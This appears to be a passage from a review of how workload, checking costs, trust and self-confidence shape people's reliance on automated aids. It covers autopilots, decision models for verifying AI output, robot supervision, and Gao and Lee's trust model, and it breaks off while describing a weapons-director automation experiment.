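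This also suggests a strategy that the model leaves out, in which a pilot saves up four commands that aren't urgent and types them together. That would turn four 10-second sessions into one of 40 seconds, after 160 seconds of uninterrupted flying. Switching would then earn about 1.26, compared with 1.12 for always flying by hand, even with the slow autopilot. So a pilot who can choose when to do the other work can make an awkward aid worthwhile, though saving up commands is much less attractive when they are urgent.

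### Pilots who disagreed about an autopilot

To support his explanation, Kirlik cites a 1985 experiment. By his account, pilots were reluctant to use an autopilot because the benefits weren't worth the time and effort of engaging it. The evidence in the original paper, Berg and Sheridan's *The Impact of Physical and Mental Tasks on Pilot Mental Workload*, is more mixed. Seven instrument-rated pilots flew four versions of a route in a simulator. The versions differed in how much flying the pilots had to do and how many instructions they had to remember and carry out later.

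In the easiest version, the experimenters encouraged the pilots to use the autopilot. They also allowed it in the hardest version, which combined a lot of flying with a lot of planning, but the pace usually limited its use. In that version, the pilots received new headings, altitudes and speeds every two minutes at first and every 30 seconds by the end. The autopilot had separate modes for steering and for climbing or descending, and the pilots had to engage each one.

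Several pilots in Berg and Sheridan's study said afterwards that when things "really got busy", only the autopilot kept their workload manageable. Several others said planning how to use it was worse than the demanding work of flying by hand. Berg and Sheridan concluded that pilots avoid an aid when setting it up is difficult or takes too long. That fits the pilots who complained about planning, but not those who found the autopilot most useful at the busiest times.

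One possible reason for the disagreement is that the instructions made the pilots busier and also changed what the autopilot had to do. In Kirlik's model, an autopilot that stays on needs no further setting up, so the work of engaging it hardly matters to someone who never switches it off. In the simulator, the pilot had to enter each new heading or altitude into the autopilot. If that took 8 seconds (an invented figure), it would use about 7% of the pilot's time with an instruction every two minutes, but about 27% with one every 30 seconds. More frequent instructions therefore add to the work of using even an autopilot that is always on. Whether it was a relief or a burden could depend on how quickly the pilot entered the settings.

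Berg and Sheridan report that how complex pilots rated a flight depended closely on how comfortable they were with the autopilot. In the hardest version of the flight, these ratings tended to be lower in a later session than in an earlier one, though the evidence for this was weak. Berg and Sheridan suggest that the pilots may have become more familiar with the autopilot. If so, the effort of engaging an aid depends partly on practice, not only on the aid.

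The experiment doesn't show whether the pilots who avoided the autopilot were right to do so. Altitude errors averaged 120 feet in the versions that pilots flew mainly by hand and 39 feet in those they flew on autopilot. But the hand-flown versions also had 21 altitude changes, compared with 5 in the others, so the difference in errors is weak evidence of what any pilot would have gained by switching the autopilot on.

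### What the model leaves out

Losing a friendly helicopter clearly hurt a crew's results, but Kirlik had no exact way to convert a second's delay into seconds of autopilot flight. He suggests treating the delay penalty, $P$, as a ranking of how urgent the commands were. The exact tipping points in the examples above therefore aren't predictions about his crews. The direction of the effect is more certain, because a higher penalty always makes switching less attractive.

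The model also includes the time lost in engaging an aid but not the effort. Kirlik thought effort probably mattered too, and the pilots who disliked planning how to use the simulator's autopilot seem to have been complaining about effort as much as time. An aid that takes two seconds of hard thought may be less appealing than one that takes four seconds of routine button-pressing. To add effort to the model, researchers would have to decide how many seconds of flying it equals, which would be as hard to measure as the delay penalty.

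Kirlik's model gives the best policy for someone who has fully adapted to the task. He didn't intend it to describe how people make decisions, and a real pilot won't necessarily follow that policy. He argues that skilled operators often come close to it through long practice, without calculating anything. This is more plausible for professionals who use the same aid every day than for students in a short experiment, and how closely people match the best policy is an empirical question.

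Finally, the autopilot in the model earns 1 unit per second whether or not the pilot watches it. In an earlier report on the same simulation, *The Organization of Perception And Action in Complex Control Skills*, Miller and Jagacinski (1989) note that crews never had to detect, diagnose or repair failed components. Leaving out the time spent supervising the autopilot may therefore be a reasonable simplification for this task, but it would be a poor one if the autopilot could fail without warning, because the pilot would have to spend some of the time saved checking it.

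## How does workload change the value of checking an aid?

The burden of supervising an autopilot depends on how long each check takes and what else the pilot could do in that time. A heavier load from other tasks mainly changes how valuable that time is.

### What a second is worth

Checking an aid takes time from the operator's other work, and the value of that time depends on the workload. In an invented example, an operator has other jobs that take ten seconds each and does the most valuable ones first. In a quiet minute there are three of these jobs, which leaves 30 seconds spare, so a five-second check doesn't displace any of them. In a busier minute the jobs fill all 60 seconds, and the least valuable is worth 10 units. Checking takes time from that job, so each second of checking loses 1 unit. If enough jobs worth 60 units each come in to fill the minute, each second of checking loses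 6 units.

Checking an aid can take more away from other work as workload rises, because a check that once used idle time now displaces other tasks, and those tasks are more valuable the busier the operator is. But adding a fourth job to the quiet minute makes the operator busier while still leaving time to spare, so the loss from checking stays the same. An experimenter could therefore add work, and perhaps raise people's workload ratings, without increasing that loss. Kirlik's penalty for keeping a command waiting represented the same kind of loss, in this case from the seconds a pilot spent switching on the autopilot.

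### When a check is worth making

Suppose an aid is right with probability $r$, and an error that nobody catches costs $L$. Checking takes $t$ seconds and catches a share $d$ of the errors. The price of time is $p$ (which stood for the probability of a failure in an earlier section). Accepting the output unchecked has an expected cost of

$$(1-r)\,L$$

Checking it costs some time but lets through only the errors that the check fails to catch:

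$$(1-r)(1-d)\,L + p\,t$$

Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

$$(1-r)\,d\,L > p\,t$$

The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents, and the right side is the value of the time the check takes. For now, this comparison assumes that correcting an error takes no extra time and that a check never leads anyone to reject a correct output.

In a hypothetical example, an uncaught error causes a loss of 100 units, and a check takes 5 seconds and catches 90% of errors. If each second spent checking causes a loss of 1 unit on the operator's other tasks, any aid less than 94% reliable is worth checking. If the loss is 6 units per second, only an aid less than 67% reliable is worth checking. Above 7.2 units per second, the operator should accept even a 60% reliable aid unchecked.

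The operator could also ignore the aid and do the task by hand, which takes 12 seconds and goes wrong 5% of the time. That costs $5 + 12p$. The table compares the options for two aids.

| Price of a second | 60% aid, accepted | 60% aid, checked | 90% aid, accepted | 90% aid, checked | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 10 | 16 | 41 |
| 8 | 40 | 44 | 10 | 41 | 101 |

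Working by hand is never the best option here. It takes more than twice as long as checking the aid, so it becomes even less attractive than checking when time is scarce. With these figures, it would be best only if time hardly mattered and the aid were wrong more than half the time.

### Reliance that looks blind to reliability

When the loss from checking an aid is 1, the operator in the table should check both aids. When it is 3, the operator should check the 60% aid and accept the 90% one. When it is 8, the operator should accept both. So the operator should treat the two aids differently only when the loss from checking is between 1.8 and 7.2.

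Suppose an experiment compares a checking burden of 1 with a burden of 8 and records how many of each aid's wrong answers people accept. An operator who follows the rule exactly will accept 10% of the wrong answers from either aid at the low burden and all of them at the high burden. The experimenter would find a large effect of workload and no effect of reliability, even though the operator took reliability into account throughout.

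There are limits to this defence, because accepting an aid unchecked is right only when the price of time is above

$$\frac{(1-r)\,d\,L}{t}$$

The limit for the 60% aid is 7.2. It would rise to 72 if an error lost 1,000 units instead of 100, or to 36 if a check took one second instead of five. Being busy therefore doesn't justify skipping a quick check on a poor aid when an error would be serious.

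Workload may change more than how valuable time is. A hurried check probably catches fewer errors, which makes checking less worthwhile. If the extra load comes from the task the aid helps with, the aid may make more errors, which makes checking more worthwhile, but each check may also take longer.

A 90% chance of catching an error may also be optimistic. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an AI agent that operates a computer for them. When people had to look through a long, detailed record of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had serious effects.

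### What happens after an error turns up

In practice, someone who catches an error usually has to fix it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this in a model with the same three options: doing the task by hand, handing it to an AI unchecked, or handing it over and checking. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. If $h$ is the chance that the redone work is right and $C$ is what redoing it costs, the checking rule becomes

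$$(1-r)\,d\,(hL - C) > p\,t$$

In the example, $h$ is 95% and $C$ is 12 seconds valued at the current price of time. Redoing work takes time, which is worth more to a busy person, so a high price of time now reduces the benefit of checking as well as raising its cost. The operator should stop checking the 60% aid once the price passes about 3.7, rather than 7.2. Above about 4.4, checking isn't the best option for any aid.

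When a unit of time is worth 1, the operator should work by hand if the aid is less than 53% reliable, check it if it is between 53% and 93% reliable, and otherwise accept its output. When a unit of time is worth 6, the operator should accept the output of any aid that is more than 23% reliable, because working by hand is hardly worth the time. It avoids an expected loss of 95 units but takes time worth 72, for a net gain of 23. An aid that is right 23% of the time provides the same gain and takes no time.

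Huang and colleagues find similar jumps between the three options, where a small difference in a worker's ability leads to very different behaviour. In one extension, workers have a fixed amount of time or attention. When it is tight, some workers who would have done the task by hand accept the AI's work unchecked, because they no longer have room to do it by hand and aren't good enough at checking for it to be worthwhile. Higher stakes could justify spending more time if workers had it, but they can't raise a fixed limit.

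They illustrate the model with data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI, but don't present this as a test. The clinician got every finding right in 45% of cases when working alone and 39% with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 37%. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. On the model's assumptions, checking took most of the remaining time but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. If the operator's checks were that poor, checking would be worthwhile only for an aid less than 44% reliable, even at a price of 1 and with corrections free.

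### How often to look

The checking rule suits an aid that produces separate outputs, such as marks on a scan. An autopilot runs continuously, so the pilot has to decide how often to look at it.

Research on this problem goes back to John Senders, who asked people in the 1950s and 1960s to watch several dials, some with faster-moving pointers than others, and report when a pointer crossed a threshold. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter recount in *Expectancy or Salience?* that attention to a dial rose almost in proportion to its bandwidth, a measure of how fast its signal can change. Senders argued that people sampled the dials as the Nyquist–Shannon theorem prescribes. According to the theorem, an observer can reconstruct a signal only by sampling it at more than twice its highest frequency. A pointer that completes at most one cycle every ten seconds would need a look about every five seconds.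 If each look takes half a second, one such dial takes up 10% of a person's time, and ten take up all of it.

This theory explains how much a person needs to look at the dials to know what every one shows, but not which dials a busy person should neglect. That depends on how much harm each missed event would do and how useful the time would be for other tasks. People also don't look at regular intervals. Eye tracking shows that whether they look at a dial depends on the angle and speed of its pointer.

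*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. In this model, the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. That seems to contradict the checking rule, under which better aids should be checked less. The two may be compatible if the time a look takes matters little compared with a missed failure, since under the rule both aids in the table are also worth checking when time has a low value. In earlier data analyzed with the model, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they improved with time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

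Researchers who study robots measure something similar when they ask how many robots one person can manage. Olsen, Goodrich and Crandall are the names most associated with this approach. As *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes it, a robot's neglect tolerance is the time it can work after a command before its performance drops noticeably, and interaction effort is the time a person needs to deal with it. The share of a person's time that one robot takes up is then

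$$\frac{\text{interaction effort}}{\text{interaction effort} + \text{neglect tolerance}}$$

The inverse of this share, known as fan-out, is roughly the number of robots one person can handle. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) compared robots that could plan with robots that couldn't, while participants also solved puzzles. Fan-out was 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without, so a robot took up about 43% and 60% of a person's time, respectively. Participants with the planning robot also did better on the puzzles. Reducing the need for supervision can therefore free time for another task, though the experiment didn't test whether people supervise less when that other task becomes more demanding.

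When someone has more robots than they can handle, time spent on one leaves the others waiting, so the value of that time depends on the work the others fail to do. A low average workload can hide periods when this happens. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements from single robots to estimate that ten of them would occupy an operator for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. Several robots could still need help at once, which would make the operator's time highly valuable for a few moments even if the operator was idle for most of the day.

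### How long to look

The checking rule treats a check as all or nothing, but people can vary how thoroughly they check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how many minutes to spend checking an AI's draft. If the draft contains an error, the worker takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find it, and the chance that it remains unfound falls exponentially with checking time. The first minutes are therefore the most useful, and the worker should stop when another minute would prevent less than a minute's worth of loss.

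If the AI's error rate is $q$, the best checking time is

$$\kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

where $c$ is the number of minutes that an uncaught error costs later and $R$ is the number of minutes it takes to repair now. If the error rate is below $q^\dagger$, the worker shouldn't check at all. Lijo's example has a $\kappa$ of 5, a $c$ of 600 and an $R$ of 10, which makes $q^\dagger$ about 0.85%. A draft from an AI that is wrong 20% of the time then deserves about 16 minutes of checking, and one from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time deserves about 9.

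Lijo measures every loss in minutes, so the model has no separate value for time, but one is easy to add. Suppose the worker's minutes become ten times as valuable while the damage from an uncaught error stays the same. That damage is now worth only 60 of the worker's minutes, which raises $q^\dagger$ to 10%. The 5% AI is no longer worth checking, and the 20% AI is worth checking for about three and a half minutes.

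The share of drafts with uncaught errors is the same, at $q^\dagger$, for every AI whose error rate is above that level. With the original figures, 0.85% of finished drafts contain errors whether the worker uses the 5% AI or the 20% AI, because the worker spends longer checking the less reliable AI's drafts. The exact equality depends on the exponential assumption, and Lijo finds that it does not hold with other detection curves.

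Time and errors have to be separate costs for load to matter in this way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a model of where to place checks during an AI agent's multi-step task, with time as the only cost. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, use time in a similar way to decide when a programming assistant should offer code. By their formula, a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance that the programmer accepts it is greater than

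$$\frac{\text{verification time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time if rejected} - \text{editing time if accepted}}$$

If a suggestion appears instantly, it might take 5 seconds to read, then 10 seconds to edit if the programmer accepts it. If writing the code after rejecting it would take 30 seconds, the threshold is 5 / (30 − 10), or 25%. Doubling the value of the programmer's time doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the threshold doesn't change. A busier programmer should have a different threshold only if being busy changes these times, or if the formula also counts undetected bugs.

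The 2023 study also shows how hard it is to estimate the values in such formulas. The researchers' best predictor of verification time explained only 13% of the variance, so they instead predicted whether programmers would accept a suggestion. Using records from 535 programmers, they calculated that the assistant could have hidden a quarter of its suggestions, 95% of which the programmers would have rejected.

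### Do people weigh the costs?

The most direct evidence that people respond to the effort of checking comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answers are often choosing strategically, weighing the effort of engaging with the task against the benefit of getting it right. They tested this in five online studies with 731 participants, who decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. They measured overreliance as the share of its wrong suggestions that people accepted.

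When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, so they could check it by looking for a place where it went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where checking without it took the most effort. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was harder to check than a highlighted route, and people who got the list accepted more wrong answers. When the highlighting changed colour after the route crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

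In another study, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. In the last study, participants chose between working with an explanation for less money and working without one for more. They gave up more money for an explanation when the maze was harder, and more for highlighting than for written directions.

The checking rule predicts the direction of all these results, since larger mazes and written directions increase $t$ and the bonus raises $L$. But a harder maze also lowers $d$, so some people in the large mazes may have tried to check and failed, rather than chosen not to check. That explanation fits the bonus result less well, because the mazes were equally difficult at both rates of pay. The studies support the rule's treatment of effort and stakes. They didn't vary the AI's reliability, and they didn't give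 people a concurrent task, so they don't test what happens when time becomes more valuable.

How people check an aid depends on the loss they think a missed error would cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that superficial review of AI-written code is rational for reviewers when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Huang and colleagues likewise show that skipping a check can serve a worker's own interests even when their employer would want it done.

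The number of suggestions people accept can also be a misleading measure of how much they check. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers work with the assistant GitHub Copilot and then label what they had been doing at each moment of the recorded session. Verifying suggestions took up 22% of their time, more than any other activity. They sometimes accepted a suggestion intending to check it later. On average, they spent about 3 seconds verifying these suggestions before accepting them, but 15 seconds when the later checking was included. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

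Putting off a check could be a sensible response to a heavy workload if the person will soon be less busy, just as a pilot might hold non-urgent commands until later. It works only if any error does no harm in the meantime and the person remembers to come back. The programmers returned to check straight away about half the time, but the study didn't vary their workload, so we can't tell from it whether a heavier load changes this.

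### Checking with the wrong reliability in mind

People can apply the rule only to the reliability they believe an aid has. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong belief on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but it switched abruptly between checking and not checking near the point where the stated costs broke even. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. It is an open question whether people respond as sharply.

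A check can also correct a mistaken belief about how reliable the aid is, a benefit the rule leaves out. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn for certain whether the AI was right only when they verify, and unverified use gives them a noisier and more optimistic impression. If people learn in a similar way, a check is worth more than the error it might catch, especially with an unfamiliar aid. Someone who stops checking when busy may be right to, given what they know then, but could keep trusting the aid after it has become less reliable.

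## How do trust and self-confidence enter the decision?

The models so far give the best choice for someone who knows how reliable an aid is and how well they would do the task by hand. In practice, operators have only beliefs about both, and psychological models of reliance start from those beliefs. Most assume that people compare their trust in the aid with their self-confidence, which is their belief in their own ability to do the task by hand.

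### Comparing the aid with oneself

Victor Riley proposed an early model of how people decide whether to use automation in 1989. According to *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a summary of his 1997 paper with Parasuraman, the model combines trust, self-confidence, workload, perceived risk, attitudes to automation, and the effort of deciding whether and how to use an aid. These factors interact. Workload could affect the choice directly, because a busy person wants help, or indirectly, if people do worse under load, notice this, lose confidence in themselves and turn to the aid.

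Riley's experiments in the mid-1990s supported only the end of that chain. Patton reports that people with less self-confidence used automation more, but that their self-confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Their accuracy by hand didn't predict how much they used the aid, and making the task harder didn't change their use of it. Dzindolet and colleagues add that Riley's participants relied more on a more reliable system, though students favoured manual control even when it was clearly the worse strategy. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence use, but that these factors interact and people differ so much that use is hard to predict.

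John Lee and Neville Moray studied the comparison between trust and self-confidence more directly in the early 1990s. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or automatically, and could switch at any time. One subsystem occasionally failed under both manual and automatic control. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

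Trust alone was a poor guide to who used the automation. The three correlations Patton takes from the 1992 experiment lie between −.17 and −.23, which are indistinguishable from zero with 18 participants. The difference between trust and self-confidence was a better guide. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, describe the relationship as an S-shaped curve. People tended to leave a subsystem on automatic all the time when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to run it entirely by hand when trust was lower. Their choice also depended on what they had been doing before and on a personal leaning towards one mode. Most people rarely changed mode within a session, even after a failure.

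Patton found a similar pattern with about 150 students who worked in a simulated warehouse. The students matched package codes while watching for full trucks, and had two chances to switch on an alert for the trucks. Those who never switched it on trusted it less than the others, but trust didn't differ between students who used it once and those who used it twice. The more often students used the alert, the lower their self-confidence was. Patton asked about trust and self-confidence only after each choice, so using the alert may have changed the ratings.

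The averages also show a limit of comparing trust with self-confidence. On a ten-point scale, students rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust, yet they switched the alert on in more than half of their choices. A point of trust may not mean the same as a point of self-confidence. Or students may have wanted the alert even though they thought they could spot full trucks well, because it let them keep their eyes on the packages. A comparison of skill at a single task leaves out that second reason, which higher workload should strengthen.

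### Other routes to misuse and disuse

Dzindolet and colleagues include the comparison in a broader framework of cognitive, social and motivational processes that can lead to misuse and disuse.

In the social route, people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are, and they may misjudge both. They tend to overrate their own ability, which leads to disuse of the aid. They also tend to expect too much of an aid they haven't tried. Students told that an aid was imperfect still predicted that it would make only about 14 errors in 200 cases, compared with 46 for a human helper. On this account, making an aid more reliable changes behaviour only if people come to see it as more reliable than themselves, which could explain why some experiments find no effect of reliability.

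Automation bias is a cognitive shortcut in which people tend to adopt an aid's answer instead of looking for information. Dzindolet and colleagues tested it with photographs of terrain that sometimes contained a camouflaged soldier. When students saw the aid's answer before deciding, their estimated chance of error was .27 on pictures the aid got wrong and .13 on pictures it got right. The researchers interpreted this as more misuse (relying on the aid when it was wrong) than disuse (rejecting it when it was right). In other experiments, students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own, and later chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own.

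These experiments differ in more than timing, because agreeing with an aid on each picture is different from staking a reward on it. The two error rates are also a poor guide to which problem does more damage. If they held for an aid that is right 90% of the time, students would make about 27 errors per 1,000 pictures by agreeing with the aid when it was wrong and 117 by disagreeing with it when it was right. The first kind of error would be more common only if the aid were right less than about 68% of the time.

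Workload affects reliance on automation through motivation. People put effort into a task when doing it well matters more to them than the effort it takes. Extra tasks, fatigue and boredom make effort more burdensome, so people can be expected to try less and rely more on the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which people overlooked failures of an automated monitoring system when they had two other tasks to do, but not when monitoring was their only task.

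Making the aided task harder has a less certain effect on reliance. It may encourage reliance by lowering people's self-confidence, but it may also make them feel that their own effort is needed. In an earlier study, people asked to think of uses for a knife each produced fewer ideas in a group than alone. People asked about a detached doorknob, which is harder to find uses for, didn't slack off in this way.

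These opposing effects make the framework hard to refute, since it predicts their directions but not their sizes. It also treats effort mainly as an alternative to reliance, although switching on an autopilot or checking a scan takes effort too, and someone with little effort to spare might skip those steps.

### From beliefs to a switch of mode

Gao and Lee built a quantitative model of how operators compare their trust in automation with their self-confidence. They extended decision field theory, in which a preference builds up over time and a person acts when it crosses a threshold. Their model covers a series of choices, each of which can affect what the operator learns before the next.

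Each mode has a true capability $C$, a measure of how well it performs, and the operator has a belief $B$ about it. If the operator can observe the mode, the belief moves part of the way towards the truth at each step:

$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{1}{b_1}\,(C_{n-1} - B_{n-1})$$

The clearer the display, the smaller $b_1$ is. If $b_1$ is 1, the belief catches up in a single step. If the operator can't observe the mode, the belief drifts back towards its starting value instead:

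$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{1}{b_0}\,(B_0 - B_{n-1})$$

The mode in use may affect what the operator can observe. Air traffic controllers can see how the radar is working even when they don't accept its information, but someone can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it.

Trust $T$ follows the belief about the aid with a delay:

$$T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n + \text{noise}$$

Self-confidence $S$ follows the belief about manual control in the same way. The constant $s$ sets how quickly the attitudes respond, and the noise stands for everything else that makes them fluctuate. The operator's preference for automation is then

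$$P_n = T_n - S_n$$

Operators using the automation switch to manual control only when $P$ drops below $-\theta$, and operators working by hand switch to the automation only when $P$ rises above $\theta$. Between these two values, they stay in their current mode.

### An aid that fails and recovers

In an invented example run, the plant's automatic controller has a capability of 0.9 when it works and 0.1 when it is faulty, while the operator's capability stays at 0.6. The run uses values from Gao and Lee for $b_1$ (2), $s$ (0.5) and the threshold (0.27), but leaves out the noise. The fault begins at step 0 and ends at step 4.

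| Step | Belief about controller | Trust | Preference | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Uses the controller |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Uses the controller |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.10 | Uses the controller |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.25 | Uses the controller |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.35 | Switches to manual |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.39 | −0.21 | Works by hand |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Works by hand |
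| 11 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.27 | Switches back |

By step 2 the operator trusts the controller less than they trust themselves, but they keep using it for two more steps. They take longer to return to automatic control. The working controller is only 0.3 better than manual control, so their preference takes seven steps to pass the threshold.

That return assumes the operator can see the controller's performance while working by hand. If they can't, the belief recovers only by drifting back towards its starting value. With a $b_0$ of 50, which Gao and Lee tried, the operator would take about 160 steps to switch back. Noise would shorten this delay, because a chance rise in preference could prompt the operator to try the controller again. Gao and Lee suggest that differences in whether people could see the automation's performance may explain why trust and reliance recovered quickly after failures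 in some experiments but not in others.

This drift is odd because the operator regains trust in the controller without learning anything new about it, and would do so even if the controller were still broken.

### How well does the model fit?

Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a similar juice plant while faults affected either automatic or manual control. Some heard sounds that reflected the plant's state, and others heard unrelated noise. Across four conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between the two modes.

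This is weaker support than it sounds, because Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data. (They also give the variance of the noise as 0.1 in the sound conditions, but their formula yields a threshold of 0.27 only if 0.1 is the standard deviation.)

Their checks on single parameters are more informative. In one condition, the full model accounted for 79% of the variance, but only 6% without the threshold and 48% without the noise. It still accounted for 77% when trust and self-confidence followed beliefs without delay. These results are strong evidence of some reluctance to switch, but they are hardly a test of whether slow changes in trust delay people. The model did reproduce the rise and fall of people's trust ratings fairly well, with correlations of .73 to .90.

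### Where could workload enter?

The model has no term for workload, but a heavier load could change several of its quantities. The most obvious is the operator's manual capability, which Gao and Lee varied only through faults. Suppose an operator with a manual capability of 0.8 is working by hand and has access to an aid with a capability of 0.7. If extra tasks cut the operator's capability to 0.4, they switch to the aid after six steps. If it falls only to 0.5, the preference settles at 0.2 and they never switch, even though the aid is now better. An operator who was already using the aid would keep using it in both cases. The same load could therefore appear to have a large effect or none, depending on whether people started by hand or with the aid.

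People also have to notice that they are doing worse. In Patton's warehouse experiment, students' performance fell in the harder condition, but their self-confidence hardly changed. Someone already using the aid when workload rises gets no evidence of how well they would now do by hand. If the aid then fails, they may take over with more confidence than they should.

A busy operator may also look at the aid less often, which has a similar effect to a less informative display. Gao and Lee modelled the quality of the display, with a $b_1$ of 2 for the sound conditions and 10 for the noise conditions, but they didn't link it to workload. In the run above, a $b_1$ of 10 would keep the operator on the faulty controller until step 13 instead of step 4. The operator would also be slower to notice that a broken aid was working again. Less information therefore makes people slower both to start and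 to stop relying on the aid, so their reliance tracks its reliability less closely but doesn't always increase.

Time pressure could lower the threshold, as it does in the original theory. Gao and Lee mention this effect but keep the threshold constant. With a threshold of 0.15, the operator in the run would abandon the faulty controller at step 3, and the operator whose manual capability fell to 0.5 would switch to the aid. Time pressure would therefore make people quicker to switch, whether they were using the automation or manual control.

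None of these changes captures the wish to free attention for something else. The simplest way to include it would be to add a fixed bonus to the preference for automation when the operator is busy. The S-shaped curve that Gao and Lee fitted to their simulated operators gives a rough idea of the result. The chance of using the automation is about 25% when trust is 0.3 below self-confidence and about 88% when trust is 0.3 above it. A bonus of 0.2 raises these figures to 49% and 95%. Reliance on the distrusted aid rises much more because reliance on the trusted one was already near its ceiling. An experimenter could mistake this for a sign that busy people care less about reliability, even though the weight on trust in the simulation has not changed.

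More recent dynamic models have tended to include more characteristics of the aid, the operator and the surroundings. Some treat a change of mode as a tipping point, where a small change in one factor can suddenly change behaviour. Extra parameters make these models more realistic but harder to test, and much of Gao and Lee's model was left untested even though it had only six parameters.

### How much does trust matter?

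Patton's review found an average correlation of about .15 between trust and reliance, which seems hard to reconcile with models that give trust much weight. The correlation may be low partly because it leaves out self-confidence. But if reliance exactly followed trust minus self-confidence, and the two varied equally and independently, trust alone would still correlate .71 with reliance. If trust and self-confidence instead had a correlation of .5 with each other, the figure would be .50. So self-confidence alone is unlikely to account for a correlation as low as .15. Personal leanings, poor measurement and circumstances such as workload presumably account for much of the rest.

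The review also has less evidence on discretionary aids than its average suggests. Patton classes only six of the correlations as concerning the use of an aid, and they come from three studies with at most 23 people each. One of the six is .71, but it is based on six people. Weighted by the number of participants, the six average about .04, which is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

These correlations also don't show how trust works within one person. They compare people with each other, while Gao and Lee's model describes how someone's reliance changes as their own trust rises and falls. Everyone in a study could rely more on an aid whenever their trust rose, and the correlation between people could still be close to zero if they differed enough in how much they liked manual control in general. But Patton found that trust and reliance consistently rise together when researchers vary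 an aid's reliability.

Trust seems to affect how closely people watch an aid more than whether they use it. In three eye-tracking studies, the average correlation between trust and monitoring was −.31, so people who trusted an aid more tended to look at it less. However, trust accounted for only about 10% of the variance in monitoring.

Evidence that workload acts through trust is weaker still. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured both trust and reliance. Chien and colleagues found that trust and compliance both rose with task load. Zhang and Yang found no effect on trust or reliance, and Karpinsky and colleagues found that trust fell as people felt busier. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) also reported that trust in an automated aid fell as workload rose. Its 126 participants had to choose between the aid's advice and conflicting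 advice from a human.

If trust often stays the same or falls under load, greater trust can't be the general reason that busy people rely more on automation, when they do. Patton reports monitoring in two workload studies, and in both, people looked less at the automated task as load rose. Trust didn't change in Zhang and Yang's study and fell in Karpinsky and colleagues' study. A busy person may therefore watch an aid less without trusting it more.

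## Do busier people follow the advice of an aid that is always on?

Patton expected busier people to depend more on an aid. She argued that a hard enough task almost forces people to depend on one, whether they trust it or not, because they can't otherwise keep performing acceptably. She cites Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004), Dixon and colleagues (2007), Xu and colleagues (2007) and McBride and colleagues (2011) as evidence that dependence tends to rise as either the aided task or another task gets harder. She cites Tikhomirov and colleagues (2022) and Monroe and Vangsness (2022) for the opposite result. But the three workload studies in her own comparison showed no consistent trend, which surprised her.

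Following an aid that is always on can mean accepting its recommendations, responding quickly to its alarms, or not checking while it is silent. A higher workload can change one of these without changing the others, and its effect may also depend on which task has become more demanding.

### More aircraft to direct

The 2004 article by Biros, Daly and Gunsch probably reports an experiment from Daly's (2002) master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, which Biros supervised. Forty Air Force graduate students and officer cadets played weapons directors, who sit aboard a radar aircraft and send other planes against an enemy. Software recommended what each plane should do. Participants could accept one recommendation with a click, or accept all the current ones from a menu. Directing a plane by hand took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse.

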